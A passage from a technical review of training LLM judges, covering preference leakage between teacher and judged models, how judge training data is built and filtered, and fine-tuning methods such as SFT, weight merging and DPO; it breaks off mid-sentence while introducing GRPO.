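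*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiments. Preference leakage means that a judge overrates a model because the model's training data came from the judge itself or from a related model. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

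Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score compares each judge's rating of its own student with the average of the two judges' ratings:

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Without ties, the figures for Gemini's student mirror these, and the score is 20%. The results, averaged over the two benchmarks, were:

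| Models that supplied the data and judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that most model pairs show leakage. But all four large scores involve Gemini-1.5, and the score cannot show which judge in a pair is biased. If GPT-4o gave its student 70% and a fair judge gave it 50%, the score would still be about 21%. Gemini may have strongly favored its own student, or GPT-4o and Llama may write similarly and prefer similar answers.

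Style seems to explain part of the effect, since rewriting the answers to neutralize their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Li and colleagues had to use Gemini 2.0 as a judge for this test because Gemini-1.5 was no longer available. Because of this versioning problem, the four large scores cannot be replicated exactly.

The study does not directly test a judge like Prometheus, which is itself trained to imitate another model. Its "inheritance" experiment used the original models as judges. A student trained on one model's answers generated the training data for a new student, and the judges still favored students descended from them, with scores of 19.3% and 22.3% depending on the instructions used. The preference therefore persisted through an extra round of training.

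Prometheus also learned from GPT-4's grading, while most students in the study learned from a model's answers. In the study's one closer comparison, students learned from a model's choices between pairs of answers, and the leakage score was only 5.2%. Training on a model's choices may therefore pass on less of its preferences than training on its answers. This is only weak evidence that Prometheus avoids leakage, because it also learned to write critiques like GPT-4's.

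Until someone tests directly whether a judge taught by GPT-4 inherits its bias toward related models, it would be unwise to use such a judge alone to compare a model trained on GPT-4's text with one that was not. Human labels on a sample are the best check. In one human-labeled test, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 erred in favor of related student models than against them. A correction based on a held-out set reduced this measure from 17.8 to 7.3, but changing the prompt did not reduce it (18.3).

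### Limits on training with a provider's outputs

A developer who trains a judge on a hosted model's verdicts is also subject to the provider's terms, such as OpenAI's restriction on building competing models. A permissive license on the finished judge, such as Prometheus 2's, cannot waive those terms because the developer can grant only the rights it holds.

Human labels avoid the problem, as does an open-weight teacher whose license allows training on its outputs. Some open-weight licenses restrict such training. Meta's Llama 2 license, for example, barred using the model's outputs to improve language models outside the Llama 2 family.

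The teacher model can also become unavailable. Once OpenAI retires the 2023 versions of GPT-4, developers can still train on the published Prometheus and JudgeLM data, but they cannot add new judgments from the same teacher.

### Why not just prompt a general open model?

The arguments from versioning and privacy support running open weights on one's own machine. They give no reason to fine-tune the model for grading. A general open model with a fixed prompt is just as reproducible and private, and it may be more independent if it did not learn grading from GPT-4. (Its maker may still have trained it on another company's outputs without disclosing this.)

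A good answer to this objection in 2023 was that general open models were bad at grading. Wang and colleagues argued that they were hard to use directly because they weren't designed for assessment. Kim and colleagues found even a 70B model inadequate with custom rubrics. In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 70B Chat often failed to give any rating.

That answer is now much weaker. Zhang and Yang prompted general open models of 24 to 31 billion parameters. Even Mistral-Small 3.2, whose scores were nearly useless, returned a readable score in all 252 calls they audited.

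The remaining reasons for fine-tuning concern performance. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a prompted Qwen3-1.7B chose correctly on only 46% of LLMBar pairs and changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. Someone who needs a very small judge therefore has good reason to try training one. Training also makes sense when the grading standard is easier to demonstrate than to describe, such as the one implicit in thousands of answers graded by a company's staff. It can also reduce position bias, as Zhu and colleagues tried to do with JudgeLM. Each fine-tuned judge has to be tested to see whether it delivers these benefits.

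Anyone who needs a fine-tuned judge has a strong reason to build it on open weights. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, and it shuts down fine-tuned models when it shuts down their base models.

### What to record so that others can repeat the grading

Missing records can leave even the people who produced a result unable to interpret it. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But their software counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and did not log when this happened, so they cannot tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

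A report on a grading run should include:

- The judge's exact name and revision hash, and any compression of its weights. For a hosted judge, give the dated version, the dates of the calls and any fingerprint returned.
- The complete prompt, including the conversation format, rubric and reference answers, and the length at which the software cuts off inputs.
- The temperature and other decoding settings, the random seed, the number of runs and the method of combining them.
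- The software version, number format, type and number of graphics cards, and batch size.
- The graded answers and the judge's raw outputs, in both orders for pairwise comparison.
- The number of unreadable outputs and what the software did with them. *MLIRBench* stores this information, along with retries and errors, for each judgment.
- The rules for ties and contradictory verdicts, and the number of items behind each result.
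- The judge's teacher and training data, if known, and any connection to the models under test.
- A small set of items with the judge's scores, so that others can check their own setup. Sunkavalli detected four of the five version changes by re-scoring 20 essays, but the smallest change would have needed about 100.

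## Building the training data

Each training example for a judge pairs an input with the judgment that the judge should learn to write. The input contains a request, one or two answers, and sometimes a rubric or a reference answer. To build the dataset, developers choose requests, collect answers, obtain judgments, discard the unreliable ones and balance the rest.

Most of the well-documented training sets date from 2023 and 2024. *Praetor* (Leng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer and much larger one, used to train a 7B judge for English and Chinese.

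| Data set | Requests | Answers | Source of the judgments | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | Alpaca | Five tuned models of about 7B | GPT-3.5 | 300,000 pairs |
| JudgeLM | Four public instruction sets | 11 open models, plus reference answers | GPT-4 | 100,000 pairs |
| Auto-J | Public preference data | Already in that data | GPT-4, with human labels as a filter on pairs | 3,436 pairs, 960 single answers |
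| Feedback Collection (Prometheus) | GPT-4, starting from 1,000 rubrics | GPT-4, writing to a target score | The target score, with a critique by GPT-4 | 100,000 single answers |
| Preference Collection (Prometheus 2) | As for Prometheus | Pairs of the Prometheus answers | The two target scores, with a critique by GPT-4 | 200,000 pairs |
| Praetor | Public instruction sets | Several models of varying ability | Two models that had to agree | About 947,000 in both formats |

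### Choosing the requests

Wang and colleagues took PandaLM's requests from the 52,000 instructions of Alpaca, the project whose default training settings they hoped to improve. Zhu and colleagues wanted more variety for JudgeLM and sampled 105,000 requests from four public collections, including one of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They first used scripts to remove items whose reference answers were obviously wrong, irrelevant or harmful, and they set aside 5,000 items for testing.

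To build the training data for Auto-J, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) defined 58 scenarios, such as planning, and wrote 332 criteria for judging responses (*Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*). They trained a classifier to sort public preference data into the scenarios and collected at most 100 pairs for each. The cap keeps common kinds of request from crowding out rare ones. The final set averages only 59 pairs per scenario, so many scenarios must have run out of usable pairs before reaching the cap.

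For Prometheus, Kim and colleagues instead started from rubrics and had GPT-4 write 20 requests to suit each one, because a rubric about whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss is useless for grading the answer to a math problem.

Lists of categories are weak evidence of how varied a data set is. Zhu and colleagues calculate that 49% of the PandaLM test items belong to categories missing from JudgeLM's data, and they treat JudgeLM's good results on that test as a sign that it generalizes. But JudgeLM's categories are mostly subjects, such as law, health and history, while many of the "missing" ones are types of task, such as summarizing, explaining and answering factual questions. JudgeLM's data does include factual questions, such as the one about the Rosslyn Mountain Boys' albums that Zhu and colleagues use as an example.

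### Collecting the answers

PandaLM's answers come from five models that Wang and colleagues had tuned on the same data with the same settings, which suited a judge meant to compare models of that kind. JudgeLM's answers come from 11 open models, and Zhu and colleagues added the reference answers to the pool before drawing random pairs. With 11 model answers and one reference per request, one pair in six would compare a model's answer with the reference, and many of those pairs are probably easy to judge. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding answers from strong closed models, whose mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

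Leng and colleagues generated answers with models of varying ability so that the answers would vary in quality. They then had another model score the answers and removed the low-quality ones. This is an odd way to filter data for training a judge, which has to grade bad answers too, although a later step that balanced the scores may have reduced the problem.

### Obtaining the judgments

Wang and colleagues considered human labels impractical at the scale they wanted, so they asked GPT-3.5 for a verdict, a reason and a reference answer. GPT-3.5's verdicts were noisy. On the human-labeled PandaLM test set, which allows ties, they matched the human label on 63% of pairs, compared with 66% for GPT-4. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues paid about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, or about 4 cents each.

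Later papers disagree about whether people or GPT-4 labeled Auto-J's data. *Self-Judge* (2024) describes Auto-J as distilled from GPT-4, meaning trained to imitate it, and the original paper supports this. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the scenario's criteria and asked it for a verdict and a critique on each pair of answers. The pairs already had human preference labels, and the researchers discarded every pair on which GPT-4 disagreed with the label. GPT-4 therefore wrote all the judgments that Auto-J learned from, but its verdicts on the 3,436 remaining pairs all match the human labels. GPT-4 alone rated the 960 single answers.

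Li and colleagues made three GPT-4 calls for each answer graded on its own. When the prompt included the criteria, GPT-4 commented on little else, so they collected one critique with the criteria and one without, then had GPT-4 merge the two and add a rating.

Auto-J's filter also makes its test results harder to interpret. Li and colleagues drew test pairs from the same pool, excluding those used for training. In a scenario with few pairs, the remaining ones may be mostly pairs on which GPT-4 had disagreed with the human label. GPT-4's 62.3% agreement with human labels on this test may therefore understate how well it judges such requests in general.

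### Order filtering and swap augmentation

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both have position bias, and a judge that imitates them can learn it. To address this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge each pair in both orders and dropped the pair if the verdict changed.

Order filtering removes every verdict that depends only on position, but it removes just some of the other errors. Suppose the teacher can't tell which of two answers is better and picks one at random each time, ignoring position. It picks the same answer in both orders on half of such pairs. Those pairs pass the filter, and half of them have the wrong label. If the teacher wrongly picks an answer because it is longer, the error always passes the filter. The filter also tends to remove close calls, so the judge trains on fewer of them.

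Zhu and colleagues instead used swap augmentation, which adds copies of training pairs with the two answers and their teacher scores exchanged. If GPT-4, the teacher, gave answer A an 8 and answer B a 7, the copy shows B first and still gives A the 8. This needs no extra calls to the teacher, but it doesn't correct the teacher's errors. If GPT-4 preferred A only because A came first, the student learns to prefer A in both orders, even if B is better.

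New items teach the judge more about the task, while swapped copies mainly teach it to ignore the order of the answers. The ablation (a test that adds or removes one component) fits this account. For a 7B judge trained on 3,500 items, swap augmentation raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped from 73.5% to 78.9%, but agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%. Training on 10,000 items without augmentation gave about the same consistency (78.3%) and higher agreement (78.9%).

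GPT-4 changed its verdict on about 14% of Zhu and colleagues' test pairs when they swapped the answers, and a similar share of the training labels probably depended on answer order. Order filtering followed by adding swapped copies would address this, but it would require a second teacher call per pair. Li and colleagues came close to this with Auto-J's data by filtering the pairs against human labels and then adding a swapped copy of each. Leng and colleagues also added swapped copies. Counts of training examples can include these copies, so a set of 200,000 examples may contain only 100,000 different pairs.

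### Reference support and reference drop

JudgeLM's other two methods concern reference answers. Reference support gives the judge a reference answer during training, along with a judgment that GPT-4 made using the same reference. It is meant to help when the judge doesn't know the facts. Reference drop randomly replaces some of these examples with versions that omit the reference and use the judgment GPT-4 made without it, so that a single judge learns to grade with or without a reference.

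The ablations again used a 7B judge and 3,500 items:

| Training | Testing | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without references | Without | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| With references | With | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| Without references | With | 73.1% | 67.8% |
| With references | Without | 75.7% | 73.4% |
| Reference drop | Without | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| Reference drop | With | 80.4% | 81.2% |

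In Zhu and colleagues' table, a judge trained without references did worse when given one, but a judge trained with references and tested without them did about as well as one trained without any. The results therefore support only half of the paper's conclusion that a mismatch between training and testing hurts in both directions. Reference drop is still the sensible choice, because it matched or slightly beat the specialized versions at grading both with and without references.

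The gain of about 4 points from references is harder to interpret. GPT-4 judged most items differently when it had a reference, so the labels differ between the two conditions. The judge may have become more accurate, or GPT-4's verdicts with a reference may be easier to predict.

All three methods look less helpful at full scale. Zhu and colleagues also trained judges on all 100,000 items, once plainly and once with the three methods, and tested them without references:

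| Size | Agreement, plain | Agreement, three methods | Same verdict after a swap, plain | Same verdict after a swap, three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 83.7% | 81.1% | 82.6% | 83.6% |
| 13B | 85.9% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| 33B | 90.1% | 89.0% | 87.9% | 91.4% |

The methods made the judges more consistent but lowered their agreement with GPT-4. The lower agreement may not mean the judges got worse, because some of GPT-4's verdicts depend on the order of the answers, and a judge that ignores the order is bound to disagree with some of those. Agreement may also have fallen because the judges had to learn to use references as well. Human labels would show which explanation is right.

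### Balancing scores and lengths

If most training answers have a score of 5, a judge can do well in training by giving 5 to nearly everything. Kim and colleagues had this problem with the data behind FLASK, a benchmark that grades answers on 12 fixed rubrics. The scores in its 67,500 training items were so skewed toward 5 that balancing the scores left 30,000 items. For their own dataset, the Feedback Collection, they had GPT-4 write exactly 20,000 answers for each score.

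They also kept answers at every score to a similar length, around 200 tokens, by telling GPT-4 how many sentences to write. Otherwise the judge could learn to give longer answers higher scores.

Training on equal numbers of each score may make a judge too critical. In the Feedback Collection, 60% of answers deserve a 3 or less, which is unlikely to be true of a good model's answers. When human annotators preferred GPT-4's critique to Prometheus's, their main complaint was that Prometheus was too critical. Kim and colleagues attribute this to training the model only to evaluate. The even spread of scores could also have contributed, so a developer who plans to grade mostly good answers might try a training set with more high scores.

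### One example from rubric to training item

Kim and colleagues built Prometheus's test set in the same way as its training data, so an item from the test set can show how the process works. The score descriptions below are illustrative.

1. The researchers write 50 rubrics by hand. GPT-4 reads four of them at a time, invents a new one and paraphrases it, until there are 1,000. This rubric asks whether a non-expert could understand the answer. An explanation that only a specialist could follow earns a 1, one that is clear in outline but leaves technical terms unexplained earns a 3, and one in plain language throughout earns a 5.
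2. GPT-4 reads the rubric and writes a request to suit it, which is to explain photosynthesis to a middle school student. It also writes an answer that would earn a 5. This becomes the reference answer.
3. GPT-4 reads the request, the rubric and the reference answer, along with an instruction to write an answer that would earn a 3 and is as long as the reference. It writes a correct explanation that calls photosynthesis a biochemical reaction, gives chemical formulas and mentions chlorophyll and chloroplasts without saying much about them.
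4. In the same reply, GPT-4 writes a critique of its answer. The critique objects to the technical terms and concludes that the overall score is 3.
5. The researchers assemble the example. The input contains the request, the answer, the reference answer and the rubric with its five score descriptions. The target output is the critique, a marker and the number 3.

GPT-4 repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other scores. For a score of 5, it writes a new answer that differs from the reference, so that the reference is never the answer being graded. Each request yields five examples, and each rubric yields 100. Kim and colleagues first tried generating everything in one call, but the answers and critiques were too similar across scores.

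The critique in this example praises the answer for using analogies, but the answer doesn't contain any. A judge trained on critiques like this one may learn to mention qualities that an answer lacks, even when its score is reasonable.

For *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) needed pairs of answers as well as single ones. They paired up the five answers to each of 20,000 requests, which gave ten pairs per request and 200,000 in total, called the Preference Collection. They labelled the answer with the higher target score as the better one, and GPT-4 wrote a new critique comparing the two. Four of the ten pairs per request are only one point apart, and their labels are the least trustworthy because nobody checked that, for example, the answer meant to earn a 4 is really better than the one meant to earn a 3.

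### Do answers written to a target score resemble real mistakes?

For the Feedback Collection, GPT-4 was given a score and then wrote an answer to match it. The label therefore records the score GPT-4 was aiming for, which may differ from the score the answer deserves. Kim and colleagues' results show a considerable difference. When the same version of GPT-4 graded finished answers from the synthetic test set, its scores correlated at only 0.74 with the target scores. By comparison, its scores correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.95 when it repeatedly graded the same real model answers from three other test sets.

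Prometheus 13B reached a correlation of 0.86 on the synthetic test set, higher than GPT-4's. It had probably learned to recognize how GPT-4 writes answers meant to score a 2 or a 4. That skill is of little use for grading answers that models wrote without a target score, and on all three test sets of such answers, its correlation with GPT-4's scores was about 0.47. Kim and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, but it comes from only 45 items, some of them from the synthetic set.

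Kim and colleagues offer another explanation for the drop, which is that the requests in their data are longer and more detailed than those in the other tests. Both the requests and the answers changed, so these results cannot separate the two causes. Having real models answer the synthetic requests would separate them.

Still, the answers probably matter. GPT-4 saw the reference answer and gave each weak answer a particular shortcoming on purpose, whereas real models make mistakes by accident, often in ways the rubric doesn't anticipate. In one of the paper's examples, a C++ program by the model WizardLM is supposed to count how often a certain word appears in a file. The program overwrites that word with each word it reads, so it compares each word with itself and counts them all. GPT-4 found the bug, but Prometheus praised the program as correct and gave it a 5. This is one example, and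 a 13B model from 2023 might have missed the bug whatever its training data, but deliberately mediocre answers offer little practice at finding such bugs.

### Judgments that don't come from a teacher

Li and colleagues note that Meta trained Shepherd in 2023 to write critiques, using online community feedback and human annotations, though Shepherd did not give scores. The later *Self-Judge* claims to be the first attempt to train a judge without scores from GPT-4, which is true only if a judge must give scores.

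The most direct alternative is to pool human judgments that researchers have already collected. Google did this for FLAMe (2024), a judge trained on more than 5 million human judgments from over 100 public evaluation tasks. Pooling costs little and avoids a teacher model's biases, but the judgments follow different standards. People who rated summaries for accuracy and people who voted for the more enjoyable chatbot answer meant different things by "better", so each example has to include a description of what its raters were asked to do. Most of these data sets also contain no critiques, and many of the answers come from models that are very weak by current standards.

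Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator (2024) trains on synthetic pairs in which one answer is worse by design. For a request to write an email declining a job offer, a model writes a similar request, such as an email declining a meeting, and answers that one well. The answer is fluent and complete but wrong for the original request. The model then judges the pair several times, and the developers keep a judgment that reached the right verdict as a training example. They train the model on these examples, have the improved model judge again, and repeat. This raised Llama 3 70B's score on RewardBench from 75.4% to 88.3%.

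The method's bad answers are still artificial because they respond to the wrong request, whereas a real bad answer may respond to the right request but get one number wrong. Some of the RewardBench gain may also come from similarity between the training and test data, because RewardBench includes the LLMBar pairs, many of which were built the same way. Keeping only judgments with the right verdict can also let through some that reached it by bad reasoning.

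Questions with checkable answers let a developer build training pairs without a teacher model or artificial mistakes. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, as in JudgeBench's test pairs. Meta used similar pairs from math problems to train J1. The mistakes are real, and the labels are nearly free of noise. This method works only where a program can check the answer, so it cannot teach a judge to tell whether a letter of condolence is tactful. A mix of checkable pairs and human-labeled pairs for everything else seems a better starting point today than the fully synthetic data of 2023.

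### What to include in each example

Kim and colleagues retrained the 7B version of Prometheus several times, leaving out one part of the data each time. The figures are correlations between the model's scores and two references: the target scores on the synthetic test set, and GPT-4's grades on Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 short requests with answers from real models.

| Training data | Synthetic, familiar rubrics | Synthetic, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
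|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| No rubric | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| No critique | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| No reference answer | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The reference answer mattered most, at least on the synthetic tests. Those tests probably exaggerate its value, since GPT-4 wrote the weaker answers with the reference in its prompt. Critiques made much less difference on Vicuna Bench than on the synthetic tests.

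In PandaLM's ablation, accuracy was 59.3% when Wang and colleagues included reasons and reference answers in the training data, and 47.3% when they trained on verdicts alone. The verdict-only training run may have failed, in which case the comparison is weak evidence for the value of reasons. A model that always chose the second answer would do about as well as the verdict-only model, because the second answer wins in 472 of the 999 test pairs. The verdict-only model's F1 score, a measure that penalizes a model for neglecting some of the possible verdicts, was also very low (0.32).

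When Li and colleagues included the scenario criteria in Auto-J's training inputs, the model often just paraphrased them. They therefore left the criteria out and let the model learn them from the critiques, but this meant users couldn't supply their own. Leng and colleagues avoided this limitation by giving each training example one of four input formats at random, with or without criteria and with or without a reference answer. This applies the idea of reference drop to criteria as well.

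### How much data, and how varied

More training data improved JudgeLM modestly. The 7B judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 75.9% with 3,500 items to 78.9% with 10,000, 81.4% with 30,000 and 83.7% with 100,000. The 33B judge reached 85.4% with 3,500 items, more than the 7B judge reached with 100,000. Developers who can afford to run a larger model therefore have reason to try one before paying for more labels.

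*Reasons to Reject?* (2023) compared judges trained on small sets of 3,000 and 5,000 judgments. Each judge labeled 1,000 new answers, which were then used to train Llama 2 Chat 13B. The judge trained on 5,000 judgments improved that model by 3.0 points on TruthfulQA and 4.2 on AlpacaEval, while the one trained on 3,000 had limited effect. Two data sizes are too few to establish a minimum, and Auto-J did well with about 4,400 examples.

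Auto-J is the best argument for a small, carefully filtered training set. On JudgeLM's test items, it agreed with GPT-4 on 74.9% of pairs, while PandaLM agreed on 68.6% with nearly 70 times as many training examples. Auto-J had the advantage of a larger, newer base model and GPT-4 as its teacher, but PandaLM's extra data didn't make up for that.

Leng and colleagues filtered Praetor's data more strictly. Two models each wrote a critique and score for every item, and the researchers kept the item only if the scores matched. Another model then checked that the critique supported the score. The researchers report that their ablations support this filtering and the use of separate criteria for every request. Human reviewers rated 100 samples of each component. The critiques and results averaged 2.76 out of 3, which would be the average if 24 of the 100 samples had lost one point and the rest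 none.

The benefit of training on nearly a million examples depended heavily on the test. On Prometheus's synthetic test set, Praetor's correlation was 0.84, against 0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was fine-tuned from. On FLASK, it was 0.69 against 0.66. A good general model from 2024 could already grade reasonably well, so the training data had less to add than in 2023.

Variety in the rubrics matters if users will write their own. Kim and colleagues trained a second 13B judge on the 30,000 balanced FLASK items, which use 12 rubrics. On synthetic items with new rubrics, its correlation was 0.45, no better than the untrained base model, while Prometheus reached 0.86. This test favors Prometheus, because its training data came from the same process as the test items. But the 12-rubric judge also predicted human preferences less accurately than its own base model, at 67% against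 74% on 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

On FLASK itself, however, the judge trained on FLASK data did better, scoring 0.52 against 0.47 for Prometheus. A company that always grades the same kind of answer against the same rubric should therefore collect examples of exactly that task, even if a much larger general data set is free.

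## Training the judge

Since 2023, developers have trained judges mainly through supervised fine-tuning, weight merging, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning, adopted in that order. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge usually learns to imitate critiques written by a teacher. Direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning can work with only the correct verdicts, because the model being trained or another model writes the critiques.

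### Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's judgments

The developers of PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus all used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model reads an input $x$, and training changes its weights $\theta$ to make the teacher's judgment $j$ more probable. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,j)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(j\mid x)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,j)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(j_t \mid x, j_{<t})\Big]$$

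where $\pi_\theta(j\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the judgment and $j_t$ is its $t$-th token. If the model gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30. Developers still use this loss as a first stage, as in *Judging the Justification* (2026).

The training loss gives every token equal weight, which is a drawback for a judge. If the teacher wrote a 200-token critique and a one-token score, the score is one of 201 terms in the loss. The model can lower its loss a lot by learning the teacher's phrasing while its scores barely improve. Some later developers therefore mixed in examples that contain only a verdict.

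Kim and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting when they developed Prometheus 2. Training Mistral 7B on pairwise data raised its average agreement with human labels on three benchmarks from 64.1% to 72.6%. The larger Mixtral 8x7B improved only from 74.6% to 75.4%. Training on pointwise data raised the correlation with GPT-4's scores from 0.417 to 0.539 for Mistral and from 0.541 to 0.625 for Mixtral. Some of this gain comes from imitating GPT-4, because GPT-4 also wrote the training critiques.

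Training a judge on one grading format can make it worse at the other. After fine-tuning on pointwise data alone, Mixtral agreed with the human labels on 64.4% of pairs, ten percentage points lower than before fine-tuning.

### Averaging the weights of two judges

The obvious remedy is joint training, which mixes both kinds of data, and this is how Auto-J's developers trained it. When Kim and colleagues tried it, the model graded single answers less well than one trained on pointwise data alone. They instead trained two copies of the same base model, one on each format, and merged their weights. The simplest version is a weighted average:

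$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pointwise}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pairwise}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that is 0.40 in one copy and 0.60 in the other becomes 0.50. The merged judge is the same size as each copy and needs no further training.

The pointwise columns below show the average correlation with GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks, and the pairwise columns show average agreement with human labels on three others.

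| Training | 7B, pointwise | 7B, pairwise | 8x7B, pointwise | 8x7B, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Matching format only | 0.539 | 72.6% | 0.625 | 75.4% |
| Joint training | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged weights | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Merging clearly helped pointwise grading. The pairwise evidence is weaker, because the merged 7B judge gained less than half a point over joint training and did worse on one of the three benchmarks, HHH Alignment (74.7% against 80.1%). The paper also gives two values for this judge on FLASK, 0.659 and 0.617. The lower one would reduce its pointwise average to about 0.61, still the best of the four.

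Averaging several models often improves results because their errors partly cancel, so Kim and colleagues tested whether this explained the benefit of merging. They merged two pointwise judges trained with different random seeds, then did the same with two pairwise judges. Both merged models did slightly worse than a single judge of the same kind, so the benefit seems to come from combining the formats. Pointwise grading was best at $\alpha = 0.5$, and pairwise comparison was best at $\alpha = 0.3$, where the pairwise judge gets 70% of the weight.

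For the released models, Kim and colleagues report using DARE-Linear, a variant that randomly drops some of the changes training made to the weights and scales up the rest before averaging. They chose it by comparing methods on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, which slightly favors it. The choice hardly matters, because a plain average did almost as well (0.652 against 0.660 for pointwise grading, 78.1% against 78.4% for pairwise).

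Joint training may have done badly because of the data. Salesforce later trained SFR-Judge and FARE on several formats at once, with much more varied examples, and both did well.

### Sorting sampled judgments by their verdicts

Many data sets record which answer is better but contain no critiques. To supply them, a developer can have a model write several judgments of each item, then sort the judgments into correct and incorrect groups by whether the verdict matches the label. For one baseline in *J4R* (2025), for example, Llama 3.1 70B wrote 20 judgments per item at a temperature of 0.7.

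In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a judge in repeated rounds, using only correct judgments. They sampled 15 judgments for each pair and kept one correct judgment at random, or dropped the pair if none was correct. They also kept equal numbers of "A" and "B" verdicts. Each round used the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss and restarted from the original Llama 3 70B weights.

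This method is called rejection sampling. The judge gained 12.9 points on RewardBench over five rounds, 8.5 of them in the first round, for which another model, Mixtral 8x22B, wrote the judgments. The judge's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%, so the RewardBench gain probably overstates the improvement on ordinary requests.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the incorrect group as well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train language models on human preferences without reinforcement learning. To train a judge, developers replace the preferred and rejected answers with a correct judgment $j^+$ and an incorrect one $j^-$:

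$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^-\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the judge made before DPO, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, often 0.1, controls how strongly the loss keeps the judge close to the frozen copy. The two models are identical when training starts, so the inner bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the correct judgment by 5 and lowers that of the incorrect one by 5, the bracket is 10 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.31.

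The loss would also be 0.31 if the log-probability of the correct judgment fell by 5 and that of the incorrect one fell by 15. DPO can therefore make correct judgments less likely. To counter this, many developers add a small multiple of the SFT loss on the correct judgments:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) and *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) both combine the two losses in training. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), SFR-Judge does too.

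Developers form the pairs in different ways. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* matches every correct judgment with every incorrect one, which would give 84 pairs in the example above, while *J4R* uses one of each. In *FairJudge*, the preferred judgment comes from a stronger teacher and the rejected one from the current judge. This trains the judge to resemble its teacher, even when the teacher is wrong. If all the sampled verdicts on an item agree, the item gives no pairs. The *J4R* baseline keeps such items as examples with a verdict and no critique.

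SFR-Judge is the largest of these DPO projects. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained its 8B, 12B and 70B models on 680,000 examples. They used three types of preference pairs to teach the models to write useful critiques, reach accurate verdicts and understand what makes a response good or bad. They report that SFR-Judge had the best overall results on 13 benchmarks and that even the 8B model beat GPT-4o on pairwise tests. But SFR-Judge also had far more training data than most earlier judges, so these results don't show how much DPO contributed.

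Meta's EvalPlanner, trained with both SFT and DPO, scored 93.8% on RewardBench, against 88.3% for the Self-Taught Evaluator. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, because EvalPlanner started from a newer Llama model that already scored 85.4% without judge training, ten points above the older Llama model used for the Self-Taught Evaluator.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

DPO usually learns from judgments that a model wrote before training began. In reinforcement learning, the judge keeps writing new ones as it improves. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each input, the judge writes a group of $G$ judgments, and each receives a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group:

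$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Leaving out the terms that keep each step small, the update with step size $\eta$ is

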